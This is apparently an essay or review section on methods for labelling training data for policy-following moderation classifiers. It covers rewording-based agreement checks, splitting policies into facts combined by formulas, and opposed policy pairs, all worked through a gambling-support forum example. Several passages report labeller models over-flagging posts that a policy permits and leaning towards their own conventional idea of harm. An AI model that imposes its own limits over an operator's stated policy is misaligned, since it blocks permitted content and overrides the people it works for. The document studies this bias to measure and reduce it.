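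The paper appeared in December 2025, but the labelling is older. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, and the *CoPE-A* card, last updated in December 2024, already reports about 60,000 labels. Zentropi has since changed its process. The 2026 model card for CoPE-A's successor, *CoPE-B-A4B*, attributes the new labels to a "4-pass LLM-assisted relabeling pipeline" but does not explain the passes.

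Because F1 ignores posts that neither wording flags, the stopping rule permits more mismatches when violations are more common. Suppose each wording flags 100 of 1,000 posts, and both flag 90 of the same posts. F1 is then $180/(180+20)=0.9$, with 20 mismatches. If each wording flags 500 posts, the same F1 allows 100 mismatches.

The 0.9 measures agreement between one model's labels under two wordings of a policy, whereas the paper defines determinism in terms of several people reading the same wording. The paper describes no experiment in which people separately applied the finished policies, so it doesn't show whether a policy that passed the loop also met the human threshold.

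The loop also does not separate the effect of wording from chance. Weng's team did this by rerunning identical prompts, but Chakrabarti and colleagues report no such rerun. Some of their mismatches were presumably noise, which reviewers could correct but could not use to learn anything about the policy text.

### One round on the forum policy

Suppose the forum's administrators have 1,000 unlabelled posts, including "The one with the green logo got me again." Their rule 1 forbids a post that "names a betting site, even in news or in a warning". The rewriting model rewords this to forbid any message that "identifies a bookmaking website, including in reports or cautions".

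Under the original wording, the labeller returns "no violation" because the post contains no name. Under the reworded rule, it returns "violation" on the grounds that regular gamblers would recognise the site from its logo. Because the labels differ, the post goes to the administrators, who realise they never defined "names".

The comparison cannot tell them which meaning to choose. Oesterling and colleagues observe that clarifying an ambiguous policy often requires a normative choice, and it does here. A description might tempt a member as much as a name would, but a rule against descriptions would also catch many posts about how a relapse happened. Suppose the administrators decide to allow descriptions. They keep the "no violation" label and add two entries to the policy:

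- **Names a betting site:** gives the site's name or web address, or a recognisable abbreviation or misspelling of either.
- **Excluded:** a description of a site's logo, colours or advertisements that doesn't include its name or address.

They then have a model reword the revised policy, and the labeller labels all 1,000 posts twice more, once under each wording. The green-logo post should now get the same label both times. The member's joke that it is "evens" whether her brother relapses by Friday may be the next mismatch, because the policy does not define betting odds either.

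The administrators could have asked a language model whether their policy was clear, but labelling actual posts is probably a better test. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, compared these approaches. They measure ambiguity by asking many readers whether a policy permits a case and whether it prohibits it, and combining each reader's two answers into a number between 0 and 1. If $\bar{x}$ is the average over all readers, the disagreement on that case is

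$$d = 4\,\bar{x}\,(1-\bar{x}),$$

which is 0 when all the readers give the same definite answer and 1 when they are evenly split. A policy's score is its average disagreement over all the cases. On policies written to sound clearer or vaguer than they were, this score picked out the ones that caused disagreement, even with language models simulating the readers. Direct ratings of ambiguity by a language model failed.

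Readers can disagree on a case because individual readers cannot decide or because they decide differently, and the formula for $d$ splits exactly into those two parts. Binocular Labeling is a much coarser measure because it has a single reader and only two readings. If the labeller is completely undecided about a post and answers at random, its two labels will still match half the time.

Revision can also go wrong when the goal is agreement. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) revised ambiguous rules to minimise disagreement among a panel of language models, and the panel then judged 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot use more consistently. But a procedure that counts only disagreement will also favour an edit that reduces it by changing what the rule requires. If the forum's labeler labels news items inconsistently, narrowing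 rule 1 to posts that "promote" a betting site would remove those mismatches, but it would also remove the most unusual part of the policy. In Binocular Labeling, people make the revisions and have to resist such changes, which will be tempting because they bring the policy closer to the model's defaults.

### From agreement to correctness

The method treats matching labels as correct. How safe this is depends on whether the labeller makes the same mistakes under both wordings. Assume first that it doesn't, and that each labelling is wrong on any given post with probability $e$, independently of the other. With only two possible verdicts, the labels match when both are right or both are wrong, so the share of wrong labels among the matches is

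$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{match})=\frac{e^2}{e^2+(1-e)^2}.$$

At $e=0.1$ this is $0.01/0.82$, or about 1.2%. The labels differ on 18% of posts. In the best case for Binocular Labeling, where the reviewers always choose correctly between them, a labeller that is wrong one time in ten yields a dataset that is about 99% correct.

Now suppose that the labeller misreads a share $s$ of the posts under both wordings and errs independently on the rest. The formula becomes

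$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{match})=\frac{s+(1-s)\,e^2}{s+(1-s)\,\bigl(e^2+(1-e)^2\bigr)}.$$

With $s=0.05$ and $e=0.05$, a single labelling is wrong about as often as before, but about 5.8% of the matches have wrong labels, almost five times the previous share. The table compares these cases with two others.

| Pattern of errors | Wrong in a single labelling | Mismatches for review | Wrong among matches |
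|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors on 10% of posts | 10% | 18% | 1.2% |
| Random guesses on 20% of posts, no errors on the rest | 10% | 10% | 5.6% |
| 5% of posts misread under both wordings, independent 5% errors on the rest | 9.8% | 9.0% | 5.8% |
| 4% of posts misread under both wordings, no other errors | 4% | 0% | 4% |

Even without any systematic misreading, many matching labels can be wrong if the labeller's uncertainty is concentrated on a few hard posts, for example when the labeller guesses on a fifth of them. The 1.2% figure therefore holds only if errors are independent and every post is equally hard, and equal difficulty is unlikely.

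The mismatch rate is a poor measure of how many matching labels are wrong. If 9% of the labels mismatch and errors are uniform and independent, the error rate is about 4.7% per labelling and only 0.25% of the matches are wrong. If the labeller instead misread 5% of the posts both times, the share of wrong matches would be more than twenty times as high. Each of these repeated misreadings also adds a match, which makes the comparison look better.

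The table's last row describes the labeller that leans towards convention and mislabels the same 40 of the forum's 1,000 posts every time. Since its two sets of labels are identical, their F1 is 1.0 and the loop stops after the first round without anyone reviewing a post. All 40 wrong labels go into the training data.

Rewording will expose some errors of this kind. If the policy and the labeller's own idea of harm have about equal influence on the label, a more emphatic wording may change it, and the post will go to a reviewer. Errors will remain where the labeller's own idea of harm is strong enough to decide the label under both wordings.

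#### Evidence that models repeat their mistakes

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) uses the term "self-consistent error" for a wrong answer that a model gives by default and repeats in all of 15 random samples. It is also unclear whether more consistent models tend to be more accurate. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) compared how consistently models applied medical concepts with how prone they were to a set of known medical mistakes. Among models with similar scores on a medical knowledge benchmark, the more consistent ones were more prone to the mistakes. This relationship held across models but not across concepts within one model, and it may not extend to safety policies. Still, an operator who chose a labeller because its two sets of labels largely agreed might choose a less accurate one.

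In the CoPE paper's own tests, GPT-4o flagged too many posts under the toxicity policy and too few under the harassment policy. The toxicity policy covers only incivility towards other people in the conversation, which is narrower than the usual meaning of the word. GPT-4o had a precision of 64% and a recall of 89% on it, so for every 100 violations it missed 11 and wrongly flagged about 50 permitted posts. On harassment, it caught only 17% of violations but flagged no permitted posts. The answer keys probably came from Binocular Labeling too, so some of the apparent mistakes may be faults in the keys, though random errors would be unlikely to produce such lopsided results.

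More capable models still have this problem. On Zentropi's 2026 toxicity test, GPT-5.4 caught every violation, but its precision was only 0.41, so it also flagged about 144 permitted posts for every 100 violations. Claude Opus 4.6 and most of the other general-purpose models showed the same pattern. Willner (2026), in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, writes that even frontier models tend to classify content in line with their own safety training. He gives this as a reason to use CoPE, but the remark also applies to the GPT-4 labels CoPE was trained on, which people corrected only where two readings differed.

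### The human work that remains

With Binocular Labeling, people don't have to read most of the posts, but they still write the policy, tidy the rewording, review the mismatches in every round, revise the text and make the final corrections. Chakrabarti and colleagues call the process "still quite time consuming". They ran it for 35 policies, including stricter and more lenient variants for each of the seven subjects.

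They do not report how many rounds a policy took, how many mismatches people reviewed or how long the review took. The stopping rule allows a rough estimate of the number of mismatches. If the F1 across all 60,000 labels had been exactly 0.9, there would have been 1,200 mismatches if a tenth of the labels were violations, and 6,000 if half were. Those figures cover a single round, and earlier rounds probably produced more. A small team of experts could review a few thousand borderline posts, but that is still a substantial amount of human labelling.

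The team says the method saved a great deal of time compared with similarly thorough manual labelling, which is plausible, but they give no measurements. More seriously, they did not have people label a sample from scratch for comparison, and they report no audit of the matching labels. A small audit would be enough. If trained people checked 300 randomly chosen matches and found no errors, the true error rate would very probably be below about 1%. For an unusual policy, they should also check a separate sample of posts where the policy differs from convention.

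Zentropi's two model cards give indirect evidence that the original labels had faults. CoPE-A's F1 on toxicity was 0.90 in 2024 but 0.77 on the relabelled test set of 2026, mostly because its precision fell from 93% to 67%. If the test items were similar, many posts that CoPE-A had learned to flag from the old labels were labelled as permitted in the new set. This evidence is weak because the company may also have changed the items or the policies, and CoPE-A's scores on sexual content and self-harm rose. Comparing old and new labels on the same posts would be far more informative.

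### What the demand for determinism excludes

Chakrabarti and colleagues accept that highly subjective categories may fall short of the 0.9 threshold. They see a possible benefit in this, because policy writers then have to state their criteria instead of relying on judgement they assume everyone shares. They are surely right about the forum's "names a betting site", because the missing definition would have caused trouble for human moderators too.

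Other rules serve their purpose less well once they are made precise. Willner gives "this feels creepy" as an example of a standard that a machine may be unable to interpret. The forum might want a similar rule against making gambling sound exciting. Experienced moderators could apply it sensibly and still disagree too often to reach an F1 of 0.9. The administrators could replace it with a rule against describing a win without mentioning a loss, which is much easier to label. But the new rule would allow a thrilling account of a winning streak that mentioned one loss, and prohibit a sober post about the win that started someone's addiction if it mentioned none. The two sets of labels would agree more often, but the classifier would enforce a worse policy.

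Leaving out intent and truth has a similar drawback. Rules against fraud, misinformation and malicious reports often depend on what the author knows or wants, so a policy that mentions only the visible text has to approximate them. The *CoPE-A* card therefore warns against using the model where a decision requires outside verification.

Lawyers face the same trade-off between rigid rules and broad standards. Dong and colleagues note that vague wording lets a law adapt to circumstances its drafters did not foresee and leaves officials room for judgement. According to He and colleagues, how much vagueness is tolerable depends on the institutions that guard against misinterpretation, such as appeal courts. An automatic labeller has no equivalent unless the operator provides one, and this is a reason to use precise policies for training data. The forum could train its classifier on the ban on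 names and odds, and have its moderators judge posts that make gambling sound exciting.

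## Splitting a policy into questions and computing the label from the answers

Binocular Labeling still asks the labeller for a verdict on the whole policy, and that is where its own idea of harm can do the most damage. Other methods ask only for smaller judgements. Somebody breaks the policy into questions that are each easy to answer, a labeller answers them for every item, and a fixed formula turns the answers into a label. If $a_1(x),\dots,a_n(x)$ are the answers for item $x$, and $g_p$ is the formula for policy $p$, then

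$$y = g_p\bigl(a_1(x),\dots,a_n(x)\bigr).$$

A wrong label can then only come from a wrong answer or from a formula that doesn't match the policy. Both are fairly easy to trace because a reviewer can see which answers produced the label.

Three recent datasets use this idea but differ in how much of the policy the labeller sees. For DynaBench, Hoover and colleagues had GPT-4o judge each dialogue against one rule at a time. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models report what an image contains without showing them any rule. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) ran AI agents' actions in a simulated environment and had a program check the recorded values against the policy.

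### One rule at a time

People wrote the first 500 or so DynaBench rules by hand, working from 25 general topics, such as tone, discounts and medical anatomy, and a list of 204 industries to keep the rules varied. The researchers expanded these to 5,000 in interactive sessions with three language models, then removed rules that were ambiguous or badly formed. Typical examples are "Do not give discounts" and "Do not discuss religion". A policy is a sample of rules on a common theme, which a language model rewords to avoid duplicates. The median training policy has four rules, and the longest have more than 80.

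A small model, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4.1-mini, then wrote a conversation between a customer and a company's chatbot. Its instructions included invented profiles of both parties and one of four plots, in which the customer either behaved normally or tried to trick the chatbot, and the chatbot either followed the rules or broke them. For some violations, the chatbot had to follow part of a rule or come close to following it. Although the instructions specified the intended outcome, the larger GPT-4o produced the labels separately from the finished dialogue.

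GPT-4o received the dialogue with a single rule. Worked examples in the prompt showed it how to decide whether the rule applied, define the rule's terms, and look for evidence in the dialogue before answering "violated" or "not violated". In one example, the rule requires food-safety guidance in any discussion of fish processing, and the user asks how to keep farmed fish healthy in a hot climate. In the sample answer, the rule doesn't apply because processing begins after the harvest, and the ambiguity of the case is rated 5 out of 10.

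If $v_i$ is 1 when GPT-4o finds rule $i$ broken and 0 otherwise, the label for a policy of $k$ rules is

$$y = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \dots \lor v_k .$$

A dialogue violates the policy if it breaks any one rule. Hoover and colleagues wanted DynaBench to be hard for strong models, so they could not simply trust a strong model's verdict on the whole policy. Splitting the policy let GPT-4o label dialogues that it might have mislabeled if it had applied the whole policy at once. The student model has to judge each dialogue against all the rules in one step.

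There is some evidence that smaller steps help. Shang's team tested Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, as a guardrail for AI agents without further training. With a single prompt for the verdict, the model let a violation through in 24.5% of the episodes that contained one and wrongly blocked 10.7% of the harmless episodes. With one call to find the relevant clause and evidence and another to make the decision, the rates fell to 16.1% and 7.7%. But this differs from splitting the policy into questions, since the model still had the whole policy.

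Judging rules separately also assumes that they don't affect one another, but in the forum policy they do. A labeller that sees only rule 1 would flag the moderator's fraud warning, because the exception is in rule 4. The administrators would have to merge the two, so that the labeller reads "A post names a betting site, unless a moderator is warning about fraud." They should also leave out rule 3, the permission to insult other members, because no post can break a permission and asking about it can only produce mistakes. *RuleSafe-VL* captures interactions between rules by representing policies as graphs, in which one rule can be a condition for applying another or can modify another's effect. A formula that only checks whether any rule is broken would lose those connections.

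### How false alarms accumulate

A compliant dialogue gets the right label only if the labeller clears it under every rule. If the labeller raises a false alarm on each rule with probability $e$, and these errors are independent, the probability of wrongly labelling the dialogue a violation is

$$P(\text{false violation}) = 1-(1-e)^k .$$

| False alarms per rule | 4 rules | 10 rules | 50 rules | 80 rules |
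|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 55.2% |

A labeller that is right 99% of the time about each rule would mislabel about 10% of compliant dialogues under ten rules and almost 40% under fifty.

Missed violations do not accumulate in this way. Suppose a dialogue breaks one rule and the labeller misses that violation with probability $m$. The final label is wrong only if the labeller also raises no false alarm on the other rules, which happens with probability $m(1-e)^{k-1}$. With fifty rules, $m=10\%$ and $e=1\%$, this is about 6%. When a false alarm offsets a miss, the label is right but the stated reason is wrong.

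The errors therefore lean towards "violation", and more so for longer policies. A student model trained on such data could learn to treat a long policy as a sign of a violation. The DynaBench prompt works against this with an instruction to answer "not violated" if the dialogue doesn't contain enough information to decide. In the prompt's example, a rule applies only to enterprise customers, and nothing shows whether the user is one.

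In practice, errors on different rules are unlikely to be fully independent. If false alarms cluster in a few confusing dialogues, fewer dialogues will be mislabelled than the table suggests. Checking each flagged rule a second time would also help. If the second check were independent of the first, a 1% false alarm rate would fall to 0.01%, and only about 0.5% of compliant dialogues would be mislabelled under fifty rules, though a few more real violations would be missed. But the same model may well repeat its mistake. Shang and colleagues applied their trained guardrail to long records of agent activity, averaging about 15 actions each. The guardrail checked each action, reviewed its own alarms, and flagged a record if it confirmed at least one. It still flagged 12 of the 18 compliant records.

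The human audit of DynaBench concentrated on examples where accumulated errors should be visible. The 743 examples had a median of ten rules and six conversational turns, compared with four rules and two turns in the full training data. One annotator read each example and compared every rule with every chatbot reply, so a typical example required about sixty judgements. The annotators' labels matched the automatic ones in 92.6% of cases and differed in about 55. For a ten-rule policy, an error rate of 7.4% per dialogue corresponds to about 0.8% per rule by the formula above. Some of the disagreements may be due to annotator mistakes, which also accumulate over sixty judgements.

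A kappa of 0.85 on the harder examples is good, and the easier ones are probably labelled better. Hoover and colleagues compare it with 0.72 for WildGuard, an earlier safety dataset, but the WildGuard figure measures agreement among people about whether a model refused a request, so the two are not really comparable. The result is also partly due to selection, because the researchers filtered out ambiguous policies during development. They checked 40 examples at a time, revised the labelling prompt, and needed four rounds to reach 90% agreement.

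For an unconventional policy, the kind of rules the annotators checked matters more. There is no particular reason to expect GPT-4o to excuse a discount that a rule forbids. It is more likely to object to an insult that a policy allows, but rules that mostly prohibit or require something rarely test for this. Judging one rule at a time makes the text easier to read, but it doesn't hide from the labeller which answer counts as a violation.

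### Recording facts without showing the policy

Song and colleagues removed that knowledge. Their dataset, PolicyShiftBench, covers seven categories of risk in images, including violence, privacy and regulated goods. For each category they defined a list of yes-or-no questions, with 53 across all seven. The privacy questions include whether the image shows an identity or bank card, a clearly identifiable face, a legible licence plate or a QR code. Three models that can read images answered every question for 8,973 images, and a majority vote settled each answer.

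A policy is then a short program that takes these facts as input. Write $A_c(x)$ for the recorded facts about image $x$ in category $c$, and $f_{c,p}$ for the rule that policy $p$ applies in that category. The verdict for the category is

$$z_{c,p}(x) = f_{c,p}\bigl(A_c(x)\bigr),$$

where 1 means that the policy blocks the image. Each example in the dataset combines seven policies, one per category, and the image is a violation if any of them blocks it. False alarms can accumulate here as well, but over only seven verdicts.

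Labels for three of the privacy policies can be computed from the same set of recorded facts. One policy, for social media, blocks identity cards and visible phone numbers or addresses but allows faces. Another, for street-view maps, also blocks faces and licence plates. The third, for a bank's identity check, blocks every image that does *not* contain an identity document or bank card, so a landscape is a violation and a passport is allowed. A model asked for a verdict under this policy would have to go against most of what it has learned about privacy. Computing the label from recorded facts only requires applying NOT to a fact that the models had already established for the other two policies.

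The labelling models can't lean towards the conventional verdict because they aren't told how their answers determine the label. Suppose a model tends to treat photographs of passports as risky. When asked whether the picture contains an identity document, it can only answer "yes", which is correct. If it wrongly reported a document in a blurry image, the social media policy would block the image but the bank's policy would accept it, so the mistake would not consistently favour caution. In terms of the earlier model, the labeller has no step at which it can substitute convention for the policy with probability $w$.

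A labeller can still misreport a fact. Song and colleagues' prompt contains no policy, but it introduces the model as an image content safety analyst and names the category of risk, which may make the model more likely to see a danger in an unclear picture. Operators could easily remove this framing, but other mistakes are harder to avoid, for instance when a licence plate is small or a toy gun looks real. Such a mistake affects the labels under every policy that uses the fact, so training on many policies won't average it out.

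All three models agreed on 97.5% of the 475,569 answers. Much of this agreement was easy, because most of the 53 facts are absent from most images. The models will all agree, for example, that a holiday photograph shows no hanging, cannabis or swastika. They disagreed on the remaining 11,882 answers, or about 1.3 per image. A single disputed answer can reverse an image's label, because the researchers deliberately chose images near the boundary of some policy.

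People also checked the finished labels. In one test, they saw the image and the policies but not the computed label, and gave their own verdict. Their verdicts matched the label 88% of the time for one part of the test set and 90% for the other. In a separate audit, reviewers also saw the label and judged whether it was reasonable. They accepted 95%. Song and colleagues conclude that the labels are good and the task is hard for people, which may be right. But reviewers tend to accept a plausible label when they see one, so the true share of bad labels is more likely to be above 5% than below it. Asking people to verify the individual facts would have distinguished misread images from misapplied policies.

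The method's clearest advantage is that the facts can be reused. When Song and colleagues wanted 14 more policies for training, they could run 14 more rules on the answers they already had. Adding a variant of a policy therefore takes almost no extra work, provided that it depends only on facts already collected.

### Checking actions by running them

An AI agent's actions are already in a structured form, while an image or a forum post has to be interpreted first. When an agent transfers money, for example, it calls a tool with an amount, an account number and a date. A program can compare those values with a policy directly, and Shang and colleagues at Amazon's AWS AI Labs relied on this to build their training data.

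They used Agent World Model, a collection of simulated applications with databases that can be reset to their starting state. Their policies come from templates in ten families, including limits on amounts, forbidden hours, protected account numbers and restrictions to a user's own records. The template "Each [operation] must not exceed [limit]" becomes "Each transfer must not exceed $500" when the system fills in a tool, one of its arguments and a number. The template also includes a short piece of code that makes the same comparison. The researchers call the resulting rule checker the verifier.

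Each training example begins with a specification of an action that would break or satisfy the policy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turns the specification into a natural user request. Claude Sonnet 5, acting as the agent, receives the request without the policy and proposes a tool call. The system runs the call from the initial state and records what happened. It discards calls that fail or don't match the request, and it bases the label on what the agent did rather than on what the specification described.

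Running the call gives the verifier a reliable record of the values, so it doesn't depend on a model's description of them. But a call can run successfully and still break the policy. For example, an application that doesn't enforce the $500 limit will complete a $600 transfer. If the record lacks information needed to apply a rule, the verifier returns "unknown".

Shang's team also had Sonnet 5 label each call after reading the policy and the execution record, so the two sources of labels can be compared on 3,311 released records.

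| Verifier | Sonnet 5: compliant | Sonnet 5: violation |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 1,930 | 11 |
| Violation | 180 | 915 |
| Unknown | 146 | 129 |

The verifier and Sonnet 5 agreed on 93.7% of the records where the verifier reached a decision (kappa of about 0.86). Nearly all the disagreements were in one direction. Sonnet 5 passed 180 of the 1,095 calls that the verifier flagged (16.4%), but flagged only 11 of the 1,941 that the verifier passed (0.6%).

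This is close to the comparison that was missing from the evidence on contrary policies. A call that edits account 950 looks harmless unless one knows that a policy reserves every number below 1,000. The violations here are therefore mostly calls that would usually be allowed without the policy, while the compliant calls would usually be allowed either way. If the verifier is always right, Sonnet 5's error rates on the two groups differ by nearly 16 percentage points, and that difference is the lean $w$. A difference this large is striking for a recent model that was given explicit rules and the relevant values.

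Sonnet 5 might instead have missed violations because it overlooked a date or a number, rather than because it followed convention. Some of the verifier's checks may also be too literal, or may apply a clause to an operation it was not meant to cover. Shang and colleagues have not adjudicated all the disagreements, and they say that the accuracy of their training labels is unmeasured. Reading the 191 disputed records would be well worth doing and would take one person a few days at most.

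They trained a guardrail on each kind of label, each starting from Qwen3-14B and running for ten rounds of training. The table shows the share of violating episodes in which at least one violating call ran, and the share of compliant episodes in which the guardrail blocked something. "Familiar" scenarios resemble those used to generate the training data, while "new" ones come from groups absent from it.

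| Training labels | Violations let through, familiar / new | Compliant episodes blocked, familiar / new |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 19.6% / 17.1% | 3.6% / 2.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 8.2% / 7.9% | 7.5% / 5.9% |
| Verifier | 11.4% / 11.2% | 6.5% / 2.6% |

Both kinds of label produced a guardrail that lets fewer violations through and blocks more compliant episodes. The verifier's labels led to the more permissive guardrail, which is odd because the verifier flags more calls than Sonnet 5 does. The labels may not be the cause, since each run generated its own examples and the two guardrails learned from different data. The test could also favour the guardrail trained on Sonnet 5's labels, because Sonnet 5 also proposed the test labels, which a human reviewer then approved or discarded. The experiment shows that code can supply usable labels, but not which source is more accurate.

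The test labels look sound. In a blind review of 100 episodes, a person agreed with 98 of the labels. But the researchers had already removed every case that the verifier could not decide, and the strict checks eliminated 27% of the candidate episodes from familiar scenarios and 38% of those from new ones. Episodes that a program can decide are probably easier for people to judge too.

Shang and colleagues argue that training a classifier is useful even when a program could check the policy, because operators often write policies in ordinary language, with no matching code, and some of the information needed for the check appears only after the action has run. The guardrail has to decide before the action runs, from the text of the policy and what is visible at the time. They agree that an operator who has complete checks should use them instead.

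### The forum policy as facts and a rule

The forum policy needs only four facts about each post:

- $S$: the post names a betting site, as the administrators' revised policy defines it.
- $O$: the post states betting odds.
- $M$: the author is a moderator.
- $F$: the post is a warning about fraud.

The label is then

$$\text{violation} = O \lor \bigl(S \land \lnot(M \land F)\bigr).$$

| Author and post | $S$ | $O$ | $M$ | $F$ | Label |
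|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member: "The regulator fined Betlark this morning. About time." | yes | no | no | no | Violation |
| Member: "City were 7 to 2 last night and I didn't bet. Day 90." | no | yes | no | no | Violation |
| Member: "You're a pathetic liar and everyone in this thread knows it." | no | no | no | no | No violation |
| Moderator: "Fraud warning: a fake Betlark page is stealing card details." | yes | no | yes | yes | No violation |

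No question asks about insults, and they do not appear in the formula. Leaving them out enforces the rule most likely to make a model follow its own idea of harm. Under the formula, a moderator's fraud warning is a violation if it quotes the fake page's odds, because Rule 4 lets a moderator name a site but not state odds. A casual reader of the policy might miss this.

A language model doesn't have to supply all four facts. The forum's software records who is a moderator. For $S$, the model could list every company and website named in the post, and a program could look them up in a list of betting sites, so the model wouldn't need to recognize Betlark as one. Whether a post is a fraud warning matters only if a moderator wrote it and it names a site, which will be true of very few posts.

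The administrators can check the entire formula. Four yes-or-no facts have 16 combinations, and the administrators can check all 16 labels in a few minutes. This check is more important if a model writes the formula, as in *SCOPE* (2026). A language model turns a classification rule into questions with fixed answer options, simple enough for a weak classifier, and writes the code that combines the answers. *SCOPE* instructs the model to preserve the original rule's result for every possible input, but the model may still make mistakes, and a mistranslated exception would mislabel every post it covers.

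Small errors in the answers still matter when violations are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts by ordinary members are violations, and the answers about names and odds are each wrong 1% of the time, independently. About 18 of the 900 permitted posts would get a false "yes" to one question or the other, and the labeller would catch about 99 of the 100 violations. About 15% of the 117 posts labelled as violations would therefore be mislabelled, even though about 98% of all the labels would be correct. A different model or a person could check those 117 posts again with little extra work.

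Changing the policy is easy if the change uses the same facts. To let moderators state odds in fraud warnings, the administrators change the formula to $(S \lor O) \land \lnot(M \land F)$ and recompute every label. To let members name a site they have just blocked, the administrators need a new fact, but only for posts where $S$ is recorded as true.

The procedure also needs a rule for unknown facts. PolicyShiftBench would count an unknown fact as false, which is lenient if the fact is grounds for blocking and strict if it is grounds for an exception. On the forum, an old post by a deleted account would lose the moderators' exception and be labeled a violation. Shang and colleagues left undecided cases out of training, which avoids wrong labels but removes some of the cases where training would help the student most. A better approach is to compute the label twice, with the missing fact set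 to true and then to false. A post that states odds is a violation whoever wrote it, so its label is safe. Only posts whose label changes with the missing fact need human review.

An operator could also train the student to answer the questions and keep the formula as code. The operator could then often change the policy without retraining the student. But the student would have to answer several questions about each post, including some that a classifier trained directly on the labels could ignore.

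### What resists this treatment

Splitting a policy into questions may only move a vague term into one of them. Several of the supposed facts in PolicyShiftBench are judgements that depend on such terms, such as whether an image is a recognised work of art, whether a pose is sexually suggestive, or whether a text contains hate speech. A labeller answering the last question will use the ordinary notion of hate speech, which an operator with an unusual list of protected groups wants to avoid. That operator needs narrower questions, such as which group the text mentions and whether it calls for the group's exclusion. *SCOPE* turns whatever its code can't compute into another question for the classifier, and that question may be no easier than the original.

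A related problem is that intent is rarely visible. *RuleSafe-VL* separates conditions about the visible content of a case from conditions about the setting of the review and conditions about purpose or justification. The fourth fact in the forum's formula, that a post is a warning about fraud, is partly about purpose, since a moderator could mention a scam mainly to complain about a site. The text will usually make that purpose clear enough. It would not do so for a rule against posts that try to lure members back into gambling, because someone writing such a post would take care to sound like everyone else. Recorded facts, such as whether a post invites members to a private chat, can only approximate that rule.

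Tone is hard to split into questions because it belongs to the text as a whole. In a post that makes gambling sound exciting, exclamation marks, large sums and a vivid account of the final minute may all contribute, but none of them is necessary and no simple combination is sufficient, so an "and/or" formula would need a long list of special cases. Oesterling's team had a similar difficulty when they tried to reproduce models' safety verdicts with such rules. A weighted score might fit better, but the usual way to choose the weights is to fit them to labels that people have already assigned.

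An objection to the whole approach comes from *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023), which found that people label the same object differently when they answer a factual question than when they decide whether the object violates a rule based on that fact. Training a model on factual labels and then using it to judge rule violations therefore introduces measurement error. For example, a person might agree that a post names a betting site but decide that it isn't a violation because a grieving member was quoting her brother's last message.

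If the forum's rule applies in every context, the computed label is right and the sympathetic reader has misapplied the policy. But if the administrators themselves would excuse that post, the written policy is missing an exception, and the formula will mislabel every similar post. A human annotator, or even a model reading the whole policy, might have noticed the omission.

Facts that nobody thought to record are dangerous for the same reason. Suppose members post links to a channel that sends out betting tips. The links contain no site name and no odds, so all the answers are "no" and the label is "no violation". Nothing marks these posts as unusual. The three PolicyShiftBench models could agree on every answer without recording that the links lead to betting tips.

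Operators can look for such gaps by also asking a strong model for a direct verdict on each post under the full policy, then reading the posts where that verdict differs from the computed label. The direct verdict may lean towards convention, but here it only selects posts for review. Some disagreements will be insults that the model flagged, which the reviewer can dismiss quickly. Others, like the links to the tips channel, will show that the list of questions is incomplete. If the model also misses a gap, it will stay hidden until somebody notices what the trained classifier is letting through.

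## Changing the policy so that the correct label changes

Correct labels are enough to train a classifier for one policy. A policy-following model also has to learn to use the policy it receives with each item, and even a perfectly labelled dataset may not teach it to. Suppose the data covers fifty policies on violence, all of which prohibit death threats and allow cake recipes. The model can then predict the label for a death threat or a cake recipe from the item alone.

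Suppose every item $x$ has the same label, $c(x)$, under every policy paired with it. A student can then minimize the training objective by computing $c(x)$ and ignoring the policy. It will pass any test built the same way, but fail when an operator supplies a policy that changes the correct label.

Opposed pairs remove this shortcut. An opposed pair is one item shown with two policies that give it different correct labels. For example, the forum's administrators might write a second policy that changes two of the first policy's rules. Rule 1 now lets news reports name a betting site, and rule 3 now forbids insults.

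| Post | Forum policy | Edited policy |
|---|---|---|
| "The regulator fined Betlark this morning. About time." | Violation | No violation |
| "You're a pathetic liar and everyone in this thread knows it." | No violation | Violation |

Each row is an opposed pair. A student that uses only the post or only the policy gets exactly two of these four labels right, whatever it predicts.

Opposed pairs must be common to have much influence on the student. If an item is a violation under half of its policies, a student that ignores the policy can do no better than give each verdict a probability of one half, at a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ per example. But if only a tenth of the items appear in such pairs, and the item predicts the label everywhere else, that student is still 95% accurate. Overall accuracy would hardly reveal the problem, so a test should report accuracy on opposed pairs separately.

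### When an edit settles the label

Making an opposed pair takes a new policy and a new label. Sometimes the label follows from the edit, so nobody has to judge the item again. Deletion is the clearest case. Let $V_p(x)$ be the set of rules in policy $p$ that item $x$ breaks, and assume that breaking any one rule is a violation. Deleting rule $r$ leaves

$$V_{p-r}(x) = V_p(x)\setminus\{r\}.$$

If $r$ was the only rule that the item broke, the new set is empty and the item complies with the shorter policy.

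Deleting a rule gives a reliable label only if the list of broken rules was complete. The post "Betlark has City at 7 to 2 tonight" names a site and states odds, so it breaks rules 1 and 2. A labeller that stops at the first violation records only rule 1. Deleting rule 1 would then produce the label "no violation", although the post still breaks rule 2. If 8% of the posts with one recorded violation also break a second rule, up to 8% of the labels made by deletion will be wrong, always by marking a forbidden post as allowed. Checking every rule separately, as Hoover and colleagues did for DynaBench, helps prevent these errors, even though one violation was enough to determine the original label.

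Adding a rule is less demanding. If a post breaks the new rule and no exception covers it, the post is a violation even if the list of rules it breaks is incomplete. But somebody still has to judge whether the post breaks the new rule.

Deleting an exception or a permission has a different effect from deleting a prohibition. Deleting rule 4 from the forum policy turns the moderator's fraud warning into a violation, because the warning still names a site. Deleting rule 3 changes no label, since no other rule mentions insults and the policy allows whatever it doesn't forbid. A model that relabelled the insult might well flag it once the explicit permission was gone, so here the computed label is more trustworthy than the model's new one.

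For AdaGuard, Feng and colleagues edit behaviour as well as policies. As with deletions from a policy, removing a forbidden action from an agent's record makes the record compliant only if it contained no other violation. When the behaviour changes and the policy stays the same, a student can still predict both labels from the behaviour alone. Such pairs show the student where a boundary lies, but only changing the policy makes it use the rules.

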